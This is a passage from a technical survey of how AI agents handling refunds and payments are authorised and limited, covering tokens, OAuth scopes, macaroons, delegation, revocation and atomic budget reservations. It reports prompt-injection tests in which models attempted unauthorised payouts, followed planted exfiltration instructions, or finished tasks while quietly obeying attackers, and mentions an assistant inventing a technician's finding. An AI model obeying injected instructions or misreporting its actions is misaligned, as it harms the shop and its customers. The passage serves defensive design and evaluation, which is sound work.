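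Those two models, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4o-mini, also ran an agent in a replica of a WhatsApp payment service. They received a message disguised as a routine update from a finance department, as in a common kind of email fraud. Each model attempted the unauthorised payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate blocked every attempt because the recipient was not on the allowlist.

ScopeGate never reads the message, so the attack could not persuade it. Such tests can find only errors in the code or gaps in the policy, and only where somebody thinks to look. The author wrote both the control and the tests, and accepts that 0 out of 48 doesn't prove that no bypass exists. The author leaves outside testers, longer attacks, timing attacks and attempts to corrupt the policy through several agents for future work. None of the tests moved real money.

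Ten legitimate calls are also too few to show how often a shop would refuse honest customers. A check that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still approve all ten about 6% of the time.

A separate comparison of 27 models measured how often they attempt an unauthorised action, whether or not anything stops it. The mean rate was 0.603 for cheaper models suited to large volumes of work and 0.189 for flagship models. Customer service involves many routine conversations, so a shop has good reason to choose a cheaper model, but it would then depend more heavily on the check.

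The rates have limitations. The author grouped the models by price and suitability, without evidence of which ones companies use. The main benchmark relied on one person's scenarios and delivered every attack in the same way, in a single turn. Real attacks may be much rarer or more persistent.

*INFUSE* (2026), a larger prompt injection benchmark published in October, offers some evidence that current models remain vulnerable. A language model judge classed 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, and a simpler automatic test gave 15.4%. The first figure is close to ScopeGate's mean for flagship models, but the tasks and scoring differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

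*INFUSE* also shows why a principal might not notice an attack. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, and it often carried out the attacker's instructions as well. A shop that checked only whether its agent had resolved the customer's complaint could miss an extra payment.

### A token for one exact payment

ScopeGate checks a call and then lets the agent's software run it. If a bug or an attacker changes the recipient after the check, ScopeGate won't catch it. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026) propose a design in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* in which the code that makes the payment can verify the decision itself.

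The agent writes a proposal with fixed fields, such as the principal, the action, the amount, the recipient and the payment route. A separate program compares the proposal with the agent's mandate, the current policy, the limits and any required approvals. If the proposal passes every check, the program issues a signed token. The token contains a hash of the proposal, a short fingerprint that changes if any field changes. It also contains an expiry time and a nonce, a number that works only once.

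The agent's software then sends the proposal and the token to an adapter, the code that connects to the bank or payment company. The adapter recalculates the fingerprint from the proposal. It makes the payment only if the token is genuine and has not expired, the two fingerprints match, and the nonce has not been used before. The adapter marks the nonce as used in the same step as it accepts the payment, so a second request cannot use it in between.

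In the shop, the control program might issue a token for a refund of $150 on order 1001 to the original card. If the agent's software asked for $450 or named another card, the fingerprint would not match and the adapter would refuse the request. If it sent the approved refund twice, the second attempt would fail. Someone who stole the token could use it only to make the refund that the shop had already approved.

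The design also records the reason for a decision separately from the model's explanation. The control program records which rules the proposal passed or failed and gives a fixed reason code. The model's explanation stays on file for anyone investigating a problem, but it can't authorise anything. So an auditor would not have to rely on an assistant's story, such as the invented technician's finding in the sofa case.

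Gong and colleagues tested a prototype on 48 prepared cases from corporate treasury, trade finance, lending and investment. Thirty-six were attacks on authorisation, eight were legitimate payments, and in four the payment was proper but the service never arrived. They compared three arrangements:

- An agent with direct access to the payment adapter made all 36 unauthorised payments.
- An agent whose own software checked the rules before payment made 20.
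- An agent that needed a token made none.

All three arrangements made the eight legitimate payments. The checks in the second caught excessive amounts, forbidden assets, expired mandates and missing approvals. They missed four cases each of outdated policy, prompt injection and repeated payment, and eight cases in which the recipient or payment route changed after the check.

The authors built all three arrangements and used no language model in the test. They point out that perfect scores are expected when a design either includes a mechanism or lacks it. The 20 failures therefore don't measure how often such checks would fail in a real company, but they do identify changes that a check can't catch if it finishes before the payment starts.

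*AgentCap* uses a similar token, which a gateway verifies before it forwards the call. Each token is limited to an approved action, session and lifetime. It can be used for a set number of calls, whereas Gong and colleagues allow one payment per token. *AgentCap* also rejects a restricted argument if its value comes only from untrusted content. For example, it would reject a bank account number that appeared only in a customer's email, even if the account was valid.

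With tokens, no payment can go out if the control program is unavailable, so Gong and colleagues recommend planning a manual route in advance, with its own approvals and records. They did not test their prototype with simultaneous payments, a compromised control program or a stolen signing key. A thief with that key could issue valid tokens for any payment the adapter can make.

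## How can authority be passed to an agent and narrowed?

The tokens described so far cover a payment the agent has already proposed. A shop must also decide what authority its agent holds before any customer writes in, and how much of that authority the agent may pass to other agents. The simplest method is to give the agent the shop's own key.

### Sharing a key

Bucci and colleagues compare this with a nightclub that admits anyone who knows a member's secret code. A member can let a friend in by telling her the code, but he can't shut her out again without changing his own code, and the club can't tell which of them came. Bucci and colleagues call this impersonation, and reserve the word "delegation" for cases where the giver can revoke the permission separately and trace its use to the recipient.

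Suppose the shop's agent, its support staff and a nightly refund script all use one payment key. If the agent starts making wrong refunds, the shop has to replace the key, which also stops the staff and the script. The payment company's log may not show which of them made a particular refund.

A separate key for the agent fixes both problems, but it doesn't narrow the authority very far, because Stripe's restricted keys don't limit amounts. Attenuation means passing on a permission in a narrower form than one holds. It is one of seven features of everyday sharing that Bucci and colleagues take from Marc Stiegler. People can also share without delay, pass on what they have received, combine permissions from several sources, take back permissions they have shared, hold someone responsible, and share with other organisations.

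### What OAuth scopes add

OAuth 2.0 is the usual way for a person to let an application use an account without sharing the password. The application sends the user to an authorisation server, which shows the access requested and asks for consent. If the user agrees, the server issues an access token, which the application attaches to each request. The service that holds the account checks the token and never receives the password.

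Each token has one or more scopes, which are labels such as "read orders" or "write refunds". When the agent requests a refund, the service checks that the token includes "write refunds". The check is the same for a $5 refund and a $450 refund, because the label contains no amount. The shop could define a scope called "refund up to $200", but it could hardly define one for every combination of order, amount and card.

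*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023), a proposed internet standard also known as RFC 9396, extends OAuth to cover requests that a scope can't express, such as "transfer an amount of 45 Euros to Merchant A". An application sends a structured description instead of a label. In the main example, the description contains a payment of €123.50 and the merchant's name and bank account. The user sees these details before consenting, and the authorisation server and the payment service enforce them together.

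A shop could describe a refund in the same way, with fields for order 1001, a maximum of $150 and the original card. The shop would have to define those fields itself, since the standard requires only a type. The authorisation server must reject any type or field it doesn't recognise, so a misspelt field name for the limit causes an error instead of being ignored.

Under the standard, listing several values in one object can grant more access than intended. An object that lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data "contacts" and "photos" grants all four combinations. To allow only reading contacts and writing photos, the application has to send two objects.

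Such a permission is also hard to narrow automatically. An application may ask the server for a new token with fewer rights, but Lodderstedt and colleagues say there is no standard way to decide which of two descriptions grants less. A $150 limit is plainly narrower than a $200 one, but whether store credit is narrower than a card refund depends on the shop, so the shop's server needs its own rule. Applications must also find out by private agreement which descriptions a server accepts. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft by an author at Raiffeisen Bank International, proposes a way for servers to publish them.

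### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard behind Stripe's hosted server, builds on OAuth. Its revision of 28 July 2026 requires authorisation servers to implement OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026), that revision was still current in September, and the agent receives a short-lived token that works for only one MCP server. A thief who stole a token for the shop's order system therefore could not use it at the payment company.

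Many connections may not use these rules. An earlier Model Context Protocol draft made authorisation optional. It also called for programs that run a tool server on the same machine to take credentials from their local settings, where the credential can be an ordinary key.

Ibrahim and Li (2026) observe in *Overlaying Governance* that OAuth 2.1 handles delegation and scopes the same way as OAuth 2.0. Zhou and Zhang's (2026) survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describes MCP's scopes as coarse. An MCP server for refunds therefore still needs its own check on the amount.

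MCP lets an agent start with few scopes and ask for more, a feature that Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that, under the July revision, an application should keep the scopes it requested earlier when it asks for another. The agent's authority therefore tends to grow during a long task. WorkOS, which sells authorisation software, gives the example of an agent that deletes a production database with a scope the user granted three hours earlier. The token is valid, and MCP gives the server no standard way to require a person to confirm the deletion first. An agent could issue refunds in the same way with an old "write refunds" scope.

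### How a macaroon works

With OAuth, the agent has to go back to the authorisation server whenever it wants a narrower token. Macaroons let the agent's software narrow the token itself. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed them for online services (*Macaroons*, 2014). In their example, a storage service gives a forum access to 401 blocks of data. Without contacting the storage service, the forum derives a token that lets one user read a single block for a limited time.

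The design relies on HMAC, a message-authentication code that takes a secret key and a message and produces a short value. Anyone with the key can recompute the value from the message. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce the right value for a new message or work back from a value to the key.

Suppose the shop runs a small refund service, which holds the payment company's key and a secret of its own, K. It wants to let the agent refund order 1001, up to $150, until 17:00 on 9 December. The service computes four values, using each one as the key for the next:

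```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "token 7731")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "order = 1001")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount <= 150 USD")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 9 December, 17:00")
```

The macaroon consists of the token's number, the three restrictions in plain text, and s3. It doesn't include K, s0, s1 or s2.

When the agent's software sends a refund request with this macaroon, the refund service uses the token's number to find K. It recomputes the chain from the text and compares the result with s3. If they match, it checks that the request meets every restriction. The service treats any restriction it doesn't understand as unmet and rejects the request.

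A $450 request fails even though the macaroon is genuine, because it exceeds the limit of 150. If someone changes "150" to "450", the service computes a different s2 and so a different s3, and rejects the token. If someone deletes the expiry time, the token must end in s2, but the holder has only s3 and can't compute s2 from it. So nobody can remove a restriction from a token they have received.

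Anyone can add one, though. To pass on a token that pays only to the original card, the agent's software computes one more value:

```
s4 = HMAC(s3, "destination = original card")
```

It then adds the new restriction to the text and replaces s3 with s4. The refund service can verify the result even though it had no part in making it. Adding "amount <= 500 USD" would not raise the $150 limit, because every restriction must hold. The agent keeps its own, wider token, so the new restriction applies only to the recipient.

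The three restrictions would also allow a second $150 refund on order 1001 at 16:59, because each request meets all of them and the macaroon keeps no record of earlier requests. The refund service has to keep that record itself.

Macaroons can also require approval from someone else. The shop could issue a macaroon for up to $450 that works only with a second macaroon from its approval service. The first contains a new secret, encrypted once for the approval service and once for the refund service. After a supervisor agrees, the approval service uses the secret to create the second macaroon, perhaps valid for five minutes. The agent's software cryptographically ties the second to the first before sending both, so that a dishonest service that receives them can't reuse the approval elsewhere.

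Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, since verification needs K. The payment company can't check the shop's macaroons, so the refund service has to stand between it and the agent. Madden (2024) adds that macaroons have no formal standard and that the best-known software library for them is not widely liked.

Somebody must also choose the restrictions. *CAPMAS* (2026), a system that uses macaroons among several agents, searches for the permissions that best fit the user's request. Its design is based on the view that no finite list of permissions can cover everything people ask for in ordinary language. Choosing restrictions is easier for a refund service, because it can copy the order and the amount owed from the payment record.

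### Tying a token to its holder

A macaroon is normally a bearer token, which works for whoever has it. If the agent's macaroon ends up in a log or a chat reply, a stranger who can reach the refund service can use it until 17:00. The restrictions limit the damage to a refund of up to $150 on one order.

The alternative is to tie the token to a private key that only the holder has. The token identifies the matching public key, and the holder signs each request with the private one. Someone who copies only the token can't produce the signature. Madden notes that a macaroon can carry the holder's key as one more restriction.

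*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) tests a broker that ties each token to the identity of the agent that receives it. When an agent delegates, the broker exchanges its token for a narrower one, and every tool call goes through the broker. The test used four attacks: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an attempt to gain more privileges and a compromised sub-agent. The broker stopped all four, whereas a typical agent framework allowed them. The broker is about 160 lines of Python, short enough for a person to read in full, as Anderson required of a reference monitor. But the system's own designers chose the four attacks, so the test can show only that the mechanism works as intended.

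Holder binding doesn't help when an attacker persuades the agent to misuse its token, because the agent's software signs the request with the right key. Holder binding also depends on keeping the private key secret. Bucci and colleagues mention a proposal by their editor, Alan Karp, for an ordinary program that holds all the secrets and uses them on the agent's behalf.

### Narrowing authority for sub-agents

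A support agent may hand parts of its work to sub-agents, with one checking the delivery record, another making the refund and a third writing to the customer. If they all share the support agent's token, an attacker who deceives any one of them can use all the authority that the token carries.

In *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), a sub-agent's scope includes only what appears in both its parent's scope and its role. A scope here covers resources, types of action and classes of data. Suppose the support agent may read orders, make refunds and email customers, and the shop defines a refund clerk's role as reading orders, making refunds and correcting stock records. If the support agent creates a sub-agent in that role, the sub-agent may read orders and make refunds. It can't email customers, because its role doesn't include that, or correct stock records, because its parent can't.

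A scope can also forbid combinations of actions, such as reading confidential records and then sending a message outside the company. The sub-agent inherits every forbidden combination from both its parent and its role. For certain budgets, it also inherits the amount its parent has already used. Software outside the model does the calculation and keeps the history of actions.

Muruaga proves that under these rules an agent can never reach more than the agent above it in the chain, but it can reach just as much if its role is as broad as its parent's scope.

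In one part of the evaluation, the system gave the expected answer in all 99 scenarios, which had chains of two to eight steps, allowing 23 actions and refusing 76. Those scenarios test whether the code follows the author's own rules, so the two public sets of attacks also used in the evaluation are more informative.

InjecAgent contains 1,054 cases of prompt injection. The system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, which require one action to obtain the data and another to send it out. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from the policy, 39.9% of these attempts succeeded. Of the 510 attacks that tried to cause harm directly, 60.4% succeeded even under the full policy, because they needed only one action and the agent had permission for it. The system doesn't check argument values such as amounts, so a shop would also need per-call authorisation.

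The other test used AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. In 609 combinations of task and attack, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call after the first legitimate one, as though the attacker already controlled the model. In the banking tasks, unauthorised transfers succeeded in 75% of cases without the system and in none with it. The success rate for unauthorised changes to scheduled payments fell from 87.5% to 12.5%.

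The protection made the agent less useful. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of banking tasks that the agent completed under attack fell from 68.8% to 50.0%, or to 58.8% when a simulated person approved the actions that needed only approval. Across all four settings, the share fell by 13.9 percentage points without those approvals and 8.6 with them. A shop would have to weigh the unfinished tasks against the attacks prevented, and the benchmark can't show how common such attacks are in the shop's own conversations.

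Muruaga also designed 24 attacks to get past the rules, and 23 failed. The other split a forbidden pair of actions between two sessions, and it succeeded because the system starts a new history for each session.

### DelegateGuard's table

Muruaga's system carries authority in a signed record. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, keep it in a table on a server instead, and each agent holds only an identifier that nobody can forge. An entry records the holder, the purpose, the kinds of data and operations it covers, where the data may go, and how many more times the holder may delegate. The table supports four operations:

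- Mint creates the first entry for a task. Only trusted software can use it.
- Delegate creates an entry for a sub-agent, provided that it adds nothing its parent lacks and leaves fewer further delegations.
- Authorise compares a proposed action with the entry and confirms that nobody has revoked it or any entry above it.
- Revoke cancels an entry and every entry below it.

In the paper's example, an agent summarising a confidential contract asks a sub-agent to format the summary. The contract contains a planted instruction to send its terms to an outside web address. The sub-agent's entry allows it to send text only to the user, so DelegateGuard blocks the outside address and still delivers the summary.

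The paper tests DelegateGuard on 45 attacks built from five office workflows, each matched with a legitimate task. DelegateGuard blocked all the attacks and allowed all the legitimate tasks. The paper describes this as a check that the program follows its specification, because every attack named a destination or permission that was missing from the entry. Two small language models given the same situations proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, and DelegateGuard blocked every one of those actions.

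Conversations over several turns were harder to protect. DelegateGuard reduced the number of attacked workflows that leaked data from 38 of 45 to nine, and the agents using it completed all 45 legitimate tasks. All nine leaks were in code review, where the agent has to post comments that outsiders can read. DelegateGuard allowed the comments because their destination was permitted, and it doesn't examine what they contain.

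The paper proves that no check of this kind can avoid the problem. A check that ignores the content of messages must treat a harmless comment and a secret the same way if they are sent to the same place. In a separate test, a monitor that searched outgoing text for secrets stopped every leak, but it also blocked four of five legitimate tasks.

DelegateGuard depends on the first entry being right. With one unnecessary outside address added to that entry, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. DelegateGuard also has no field for an amount or an expiry time, so a shop would have to add both before using it for refunds.

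DelegateGuard and *AgentCap* both limit how many times agents may pass authority on. Bucci and colleagues consider such limits a mistake, because an agent that can't delegate can still share its credential or relay another agent's requests, and then the records show the wrong agent. This objection is serious when agents belong to different companies but weaker inside one shop, because DelegateGuard is meant to check messages between agents as well as their tool calls, and the shop can keep credentials away from the models.

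### Taking authority back

At 14:00 the shop discovers that its support agent has been making wrong refunds and revokes the agent's authority. The effect of the revocation depends on where the authority is recorded.

| | Self-contained token | Entry in a server's table |
|---|---|---|
| Routine check | Verify the token and its restrictions | Look up the entry and those above it |
| If the table or issuer is unavailable | Checks can continue | The system has to refuse requests |
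| When revocation takes effect | When the token expires, unless the service also checks a revocation record | At the next check |
| Sub-agents' permissions | May last until they expire | End with the parent's |

The speed of the check matters little for refunds. Tran-Truong and colleagues measured one to two microseconds for DelegateGuard's check, and Muruaga's took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases. Neither figure includes the time to contact a remote server.

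Availability matters more, because if the table goes down, the shop can't make refunds through its agents. With self-contained tokens it still can, but an agent whose authority the shop revoked at 14:00 may keep acting until 17:00.

Birgisson and colleagues suggest making macaroons last only seconds, or requiring fresh proof from a service that tracks revocations. The second method brings back the dependence on a server. The refund service could also discard the secret K behind token 7731. That would invalidate the agent's macaroon and every one derived from it, but the shop couldn't use this method to stop only one sub-agent.

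*AgentCap* combines the two approaches. Its gateway can verify a token's signature without contacting the issuer, but it also checks whether anyone has revoked the token. Bucci and colleagues recommend giving permissions an expiry time even where the system keeps a list of revoked ones, because the system can delete each permission from the list after it expires.

Cancelling everything below a revoked entry may remove too much access when two agents share a helper. If the support agent and the nightly script both use a sub-agent that looks up orders, the script should not lose it because the support agent misbehaved. Zhou and Zhang's VERA system removes individual links and lets a shared agent keep working as long as another valid chain of permission leads to it. In DelegateGuard, the script would need to give the helper a separate entry.

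Revoking an agent's authority can't recall a payment that has already gone out. Zhou and Zhang also warn that delayed work, such as a queued message, may go out after someone has withdrawn approval. The system should therefore check that a queued refund is still authorised when it leaves the queue.

### New credentials or existing identity systems?

Supporters of capabilities want services to check for proof that someone authorised a request, rather than check who is making it. Bucci and colleagues argue that identity is a poor basis for authorisation when an agent may exist for only a few seconds and can't be held responsible. Capabilities also let an agent delegate to a helper without waiting for an administrator to create an account for the helper.

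*CAPMAS* also objects that ordinary identity systems require agents to contact a central server at every step of a chain. *AIP* (2026) points out that each organisation runs its own OAuth server, and that one server can't verify another's tokens without prior arrangement. It also claims that exchanging one OAuth token for another loses the record of who delegated to whom. Muruaga disagrees, because the OAuth standard for exchanging tokens includes a field that can list each party in turn. But this list doesn't narrow anyone's authority.

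South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, prefer to extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, the related standard for logging in. OpenID Connect already gives applications a token with information about the user, and the paper proposes similar tokens for agents, including one that records the delegation. A user could also set a policy in one place for all their agents. South and colleagues argue mainly that these protocols have already held up through years of use across the internet and that companies could keep their existing systems. Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, proposes a similar extension with a format for delegation chains.

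Ibrahim and Li of Huawei agree that companies should reuse their existing rules but object that a token's contents can't change after it is issued. They record delegations as links in a graph, alongside the company's existing permissions. An agent may open a folder only if a chain of links connects it to a person who may open that folder, and only while it is working in the right setting. If a supervisor leaves the shop and loses her access, every agent that relied on it loses access too, and no one has to find the agents' tokens.

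The two sides disagree less than they seem to. *AIP* accepts that OAuth remains the better choice for people logging in to services within one organisation, and that macaroons work well when one organisation runs all the services that check them. Muruaga's system is meant to start from an OAuth grant and narrow it. A shop could similarly use its existing login system to identify staff and agents, and have its refund service issue macaroons for particular orders.

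The disagreement matters more for a buyer's agent, which has to prove its authority to merchants and banks that its principal doesn't control. *AI Identity* (2026) found no widely deployed token format that carries a verifiable chain of delegation, and no ready-to-use standard that lets every service along the chain trace a request back to a person. Payment companies are trying to fill part of this gap with mandates, signed statements of what a user has authorised an agent to buy.

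## How is a spending total enforced across retries and parallel agents?

The shop's limits of $200 on an order and $1,000 a day apply to totals, but ScopeGate and macaroons keep no record of earlier refunds. The software that enforces the limits needs that record. It also has to handle simultaneous refunds and refunds whose outcome is unknown.

### Three ways to exceed a limit

A check on each call separately would block a $450 refund but allow three $150 refunds, so the customer could still receive $450 without a supervisor's approval.

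Spending limits inside tokens also don't cap the total across tokens. Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, points out that the Agent Identity Protocol sets a ceiling for each token and leaves control of cumulative spending to the software that runs the agents.

A program can catch the split by adding up earlier refunds on the order. The second $150 would bring the order's total to $300, so the program refuses it. But a simple running total still fails when the shop serves several customers at once. Suppose the shop has refunded $850 today and two copies of its agent each want to refund $120:

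| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Refunded today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the total, $850 | | $850 |
| 2 | | Reads the total, $850 | $850 |
| 3 | Calculates $970 and pays | | $970 |
| 4 | | Calculates $970 and pays | $1,090 |

Each agent did the sum correctly, but the total agent B used was out of date by the time it paid. Programmers call this a race condition. The gap between reading the total and paying may last only milliseconds, but it could last an hour if a supervisor has to approve the refund in between.

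The software can also pay a $150 refund twice if the first confirmation is lost and it retries. If it adds a refund to its total only after receiving a confirmation, the total will then be $150 too low.

An idempotency key prevents a retry from causing a second payment or refund if every retry carries the same key, because the payment company returns the result of the first request whenever the key is repeated. The company should also reject a request that reuses the key with a different amount or recipient.

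But if the software reports an error to the model, the model may make a new tool call for the same refund. Software that creates a new key for every tool call would then cause a second payment.

### Testing and reserving in one step

To hold a total, the software has to count refunds that are still in progress as well as those that have finished. The rule is:

```
settled + reserved + requested <= limit
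```

"Settled" is the money that has gone out, "reserved" is the money set aside for refunds in progress, and "requested" is the new refund. The software has to test this rule and add the new amount to "reserved" in one atomic step, which means that no other request can read or change the totals in between. A database can do both with one instruction:

```
UPDATE daily_refunds
SET reserved = reserved + 120
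WHERE day = '2026-12-09'
  AND settled + reserved + 120 <= 1000
```

If the instruction changes a row, it has reserved the money for the refund. If it changes no rows, there wasn't enough money left, and the software refuses the refund.

In the race above, agent A's request gives 850 + 0 + 120 = 970, so the database reserves $120. Agent B's request then gives 850 + 120 + 120 = 1,090, and the database refuses it. Agent B can pass that customer to a supervisor.

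*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with a purchasing agent. Two $4,000 proposals arrive together when only $5,000 of the month's budget remains, and the reservation store accepts one and refuses the other. The white paper, written by ChainIT executives about the company's own protocol, describes the design but doesn't test it.

The shop has a limit for each order and a daily limit, so its software should test both in the same database transaction. Otherwise a refund could pass the daily test, fail the order test and leave behind an unused reservation.

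The totals also have to persist when the software restarts. If it keeps them only in memory and crashes after refunding $900, it starts again from zero and can refund another $1,000. A total kept in the conversation similarly starts from zero with every new customer.

With durable totals in place, each refund follows a fixed sequence:

1. Reserve: the software tests the limits, sets the money aside and records the order, the amount, the destination and the idempotency key.
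2. Execute: it sends the refund to the payment company with that key.
3. Reconcile: it compares its own record with the payment company's and moves the money from "reserved" to "settled" if the refund went out.

The software has to record the reservation before it makes the payment. If it crashes between the two steps, it finds the unfinished record when it restarts and can check with the payment company whether the payment went through. If it paid first and crashed before recording anything, there would be no record to follow up.

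### Why an uncertain refund must stay charged

Reconciliation is easy when the payment company reports success or failure, and harder when it doesn't answer. Suppose the shop has settled $850 of a $1,000 budget and reserved the last $150 for a refund that then times out. The software can return the $150 to the budget or keep counting it against the budget.

| | The refund went out | The refund did not go out |
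|---|---|---|
| Put the $150 back | The agent can refund another $150, for a total of $1,150 | The total can still reach $1,000 but not exceed it |
| Keep the $150 charged | The total is $1,000 | The total is $850, and $150 is unavailable until somebody finds out |

When a refund times out, returning its amount to the available budget can let the total exceed the limit, and this can happen again after every timeout. Schrock prefers to keep counting the amount against the limit, because that can only delay refunds to other customers. Blackburn and colleagues likewise treat a timeout after a possible payment as an unknown state, and require the software to look up the original payment before it sends another.

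Even if a lookup finds no refund, the original request may still be on its way. The payment company might report at 14:01 that it has no such refund, the shop might release the $150 at 14:02, and the delayed request might arrive at 14:03. Before the shop releases the money, it needs a way to make sure that the original request can no longer succeed.

### How AID-Guard follows a refund to its outcome

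*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) presents a protocol for this problem. In its example, a user approves one reimbursement email with a fixed recipient and attachment. A compromised agent might change the recipient after the approval but before the email is sent. Or the email service might send the message but its confirmation might be lost, so that a retry sends a second email. In both cases the approval was correct, but what happened afterwards did not match it.

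AID-Guard starts from a manifest, a list of permitted actions that the user reviews and signs. The agent may propose a call, but it doesn't hold the credential for making it. Trusted software rebuilds the details of the proposal from its own records and compares them with the manifest. A successful comparison doesn't yet permit anything. The request still has to pass three checkpoints and a final check:

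1. H1 ties the evaluated request to one transaction, so the agent can't use the same evaluation twice.
2. H2 repeats the checks, reserves one use from the user's quota and issues one capability for the request. If the policy requires the user's confirmation, H2 also uses that up. All of this happens in one database transaction.
3. H3 takes place where the credential is. It checks the capability and its holder again, then marks the capability as claimed and the reservation as in flight. Only one claim can succeed.
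4. At commit, just before the action, the software reloads the approved request and sends exactly that. If the approval depended on a record that can change, the outside service must refuse the request when the record is no longer in the approved version.

The checks are repeated because permissions and records can change between checkpoints. For a $150 refund on order 1001, the final check could show that a staff member had already refunded the same order a minute earlier.

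AID-Guard keeps the reservation in place until it establishes the outcome. If the service confirms the action, AID-Guard records it and the use is consumed. If the response is lost, the use still counts against the limit, and AID-Guard issues no replacement while it queries the service for the outcome.

To free the reservation, AID-Guard needs proof that the action didn't happen and what Tong and colleagues call a delivery fence, which makes the service reject the original request if it arrives late. The fence is necessary because a request may still be in transit after the shop's software stops retrying. Once the fence is in place, AID-Guard either releases the reservation or transfers it to one replacement request, so one approval can never produce two payments.

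This kind of recovery works only if the outside service gives each request a lasting identity, lets the shop cancel it permanently, reports its final state reliably and keeps that information long enough. Otherwise, AID-Guard leaves the use charged until an authorised person or a procedure designed for that service resolves the request's status.

AID-Guard's quota counts uses, not dollars. A quota of five would allow five approved refunds of any size the manifest permits, so the shop would have to add its own check on the daily total. H2 would be a natural place for that check because it already makes a reservation in one atomic step.

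### What the AID-Guard trials found

Tong and colleagues tested the protocol on payments, but not refunds, in Stripe's test mode, which moves no real money. The main set had 210 trials, 30 each of seven kinds, including exact repeats, conflicting requests, duplicate deliveries and attempts to bypass the protocol without a credential. Every trial ended as they had predicted in writing. Stripe's records contained exactly one payment for each trial that should have created one, and none for the attempted bypasses.

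In 30 further trials, the researchers cancelled a payment that Stripe had already created, checked that Stripe rejected a later attempt to complete it, and then made one replacement. In another 30, they sent the instructions to complete and to cancel a payment at the same moment. The cancellation took effect first every time, so these trials didn't test what happens when the completion does. The evidence for payments that complete comes from the other trials. If a fault occurred in one in ten of these simultaneous attempts, there would be about a 4% chance of not seeing it in 30 trials.

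They also ran ten trials with Resend, an email service that keeps idempotency keys for 24 hours. A retry after that could count as a new request. A shop therefore has to know how long its payment company keeps a key, and resolve any uncertain refund before it expires.

Tong and colleagues tested AID-Guard with a simulated service, removing one part of the protocol at a time. Without the check at commit, altered requests went through. Removing either single-use capabilities or the delivery fence led to no extra payments, because the simulated service's own protections caught the repeats. The researchers say this doesn't prove that those parts are unnecessary, but a shop whose payment company handles idempotency well has little evidence of what they would add.

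A separate test measured what AID-Guard adds once another defence has approved an action. The test took approved actions from four setups, one of them Progent and one with no added defence, and applied five attacks to each action, such as changing the request or replaying it in another session. Without AID-Guard, the 20 attacks caused 12 unauthorised actions and four duplicates, and the simulated service rejected the other four. AID-Guard blocked all 20 and let all eight legitimate actions through. The attacks targeted a stage that the other defences weren't built to cover, so the result doesn't rank the defences.

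#### Blocked attacks and unfinished tasks

The best-known figures come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks that Muruaga also used. They measure whether a call matches the user's approval, not whether total spending stays within a limit. Tong and colleagues submitted 44 prepared attacks directly, as though an attacker fully controlled the agent. All 44 succeeded without protection, while AID-Guard blocked them all and admitted all 44 matching legitimate proposals.

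The legitimate proposals matched because the authors built the manifests from the benchmark's own correct answers. When a language model had to work out the calls itself, exact approval stopped much of its ordinary work:

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed without AID-Guard | With exact approval | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41 of 48 | 20 of 48 | 43.8 percentage points |
| Qwen3 Max | 42 of 48 | 25 of 48 | 35.4 percentage points |

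Across both models, 38 attempts failed only when AID-Guard was in use. In 33 of them, the model called a permitted tool with values that didn't match the approved ones. For example, an agent could fail this way by wording a message differently from the approved text.

How much protection AID-Guard added depended on the attacker. Under ordinary prompt injection, unprotected DeepSeek carried out the attack in only one of 144 runs and unprotected Qwen in seven of 144, and AID-Guard reduced both to zero. Spotlighting, a much simpler method that marks untrusted text in the prompt, also reached zero with DeepSeek, which still completed 41 of the 48 ordinary tasks. But when Qwen was told to make the attacker's calls, Spotlighting let 29 of 44 attacks succeed and Progent let 14 succeed, while AID-Guard again allowed none. Exact approval is therefore most useful if the shop assumes that an attacker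 may take over the model completely.

A looser form of approval recovered some of the lost work. It let certain values vary within set bounds and allowed up to three uses of each permission. In a new run, DeepSeek completed 22 tasks under this form and 12 under exact approval, while Qwen completed 26 and 17, respectively. None of the 864 attacks in that run succeeded under any form of approval. The experiment could not control the models' random variation, so the looser form may not have caused the whole improvement.

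Refunds should suffer less than these tasks did, because ordinary software can copy the exact values from the payment record.

The prototype is also slow. A protected action took a median of 6.8 seconds on the authors' computer, compared with 2.9 seconds without protection, and recovery from a lost response took about ten seconds. A customer waiting for a refund might accept these delays, but a busy shop would want something faster.

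### Dividing a budget among agents

So far, the shop's agents have all drawn on one daily total. The support agent may also give each of three sub-agents its own budget. If it gives each of them a copy of its $1,000 permission, the copies together allow $3,000. Each copy still follows the rule that authority may only get narrower, because it allows no more than the original.

| | Limit copied to three agents | Limit divided among them |
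|---|---|---|
| Agent A | $1,000 | $400 |
| Agent B | $1,000 | $300 |
| Agent C | $1,000 | $300 |
| Most they can refund together | $3,000 | $1,000 |

Schrock's draft describes a way to enforce the second column. It defines a bounded capability receipt, a signed document that states what an agent may do, how much it may spend and when the permission ends. A receipt for $1,000 still shows $1,000 after the agent has spent $900, so the draft combines it with a shared store that holds the actual balance. Any service that accepts the receipt must first reserve money from that store.

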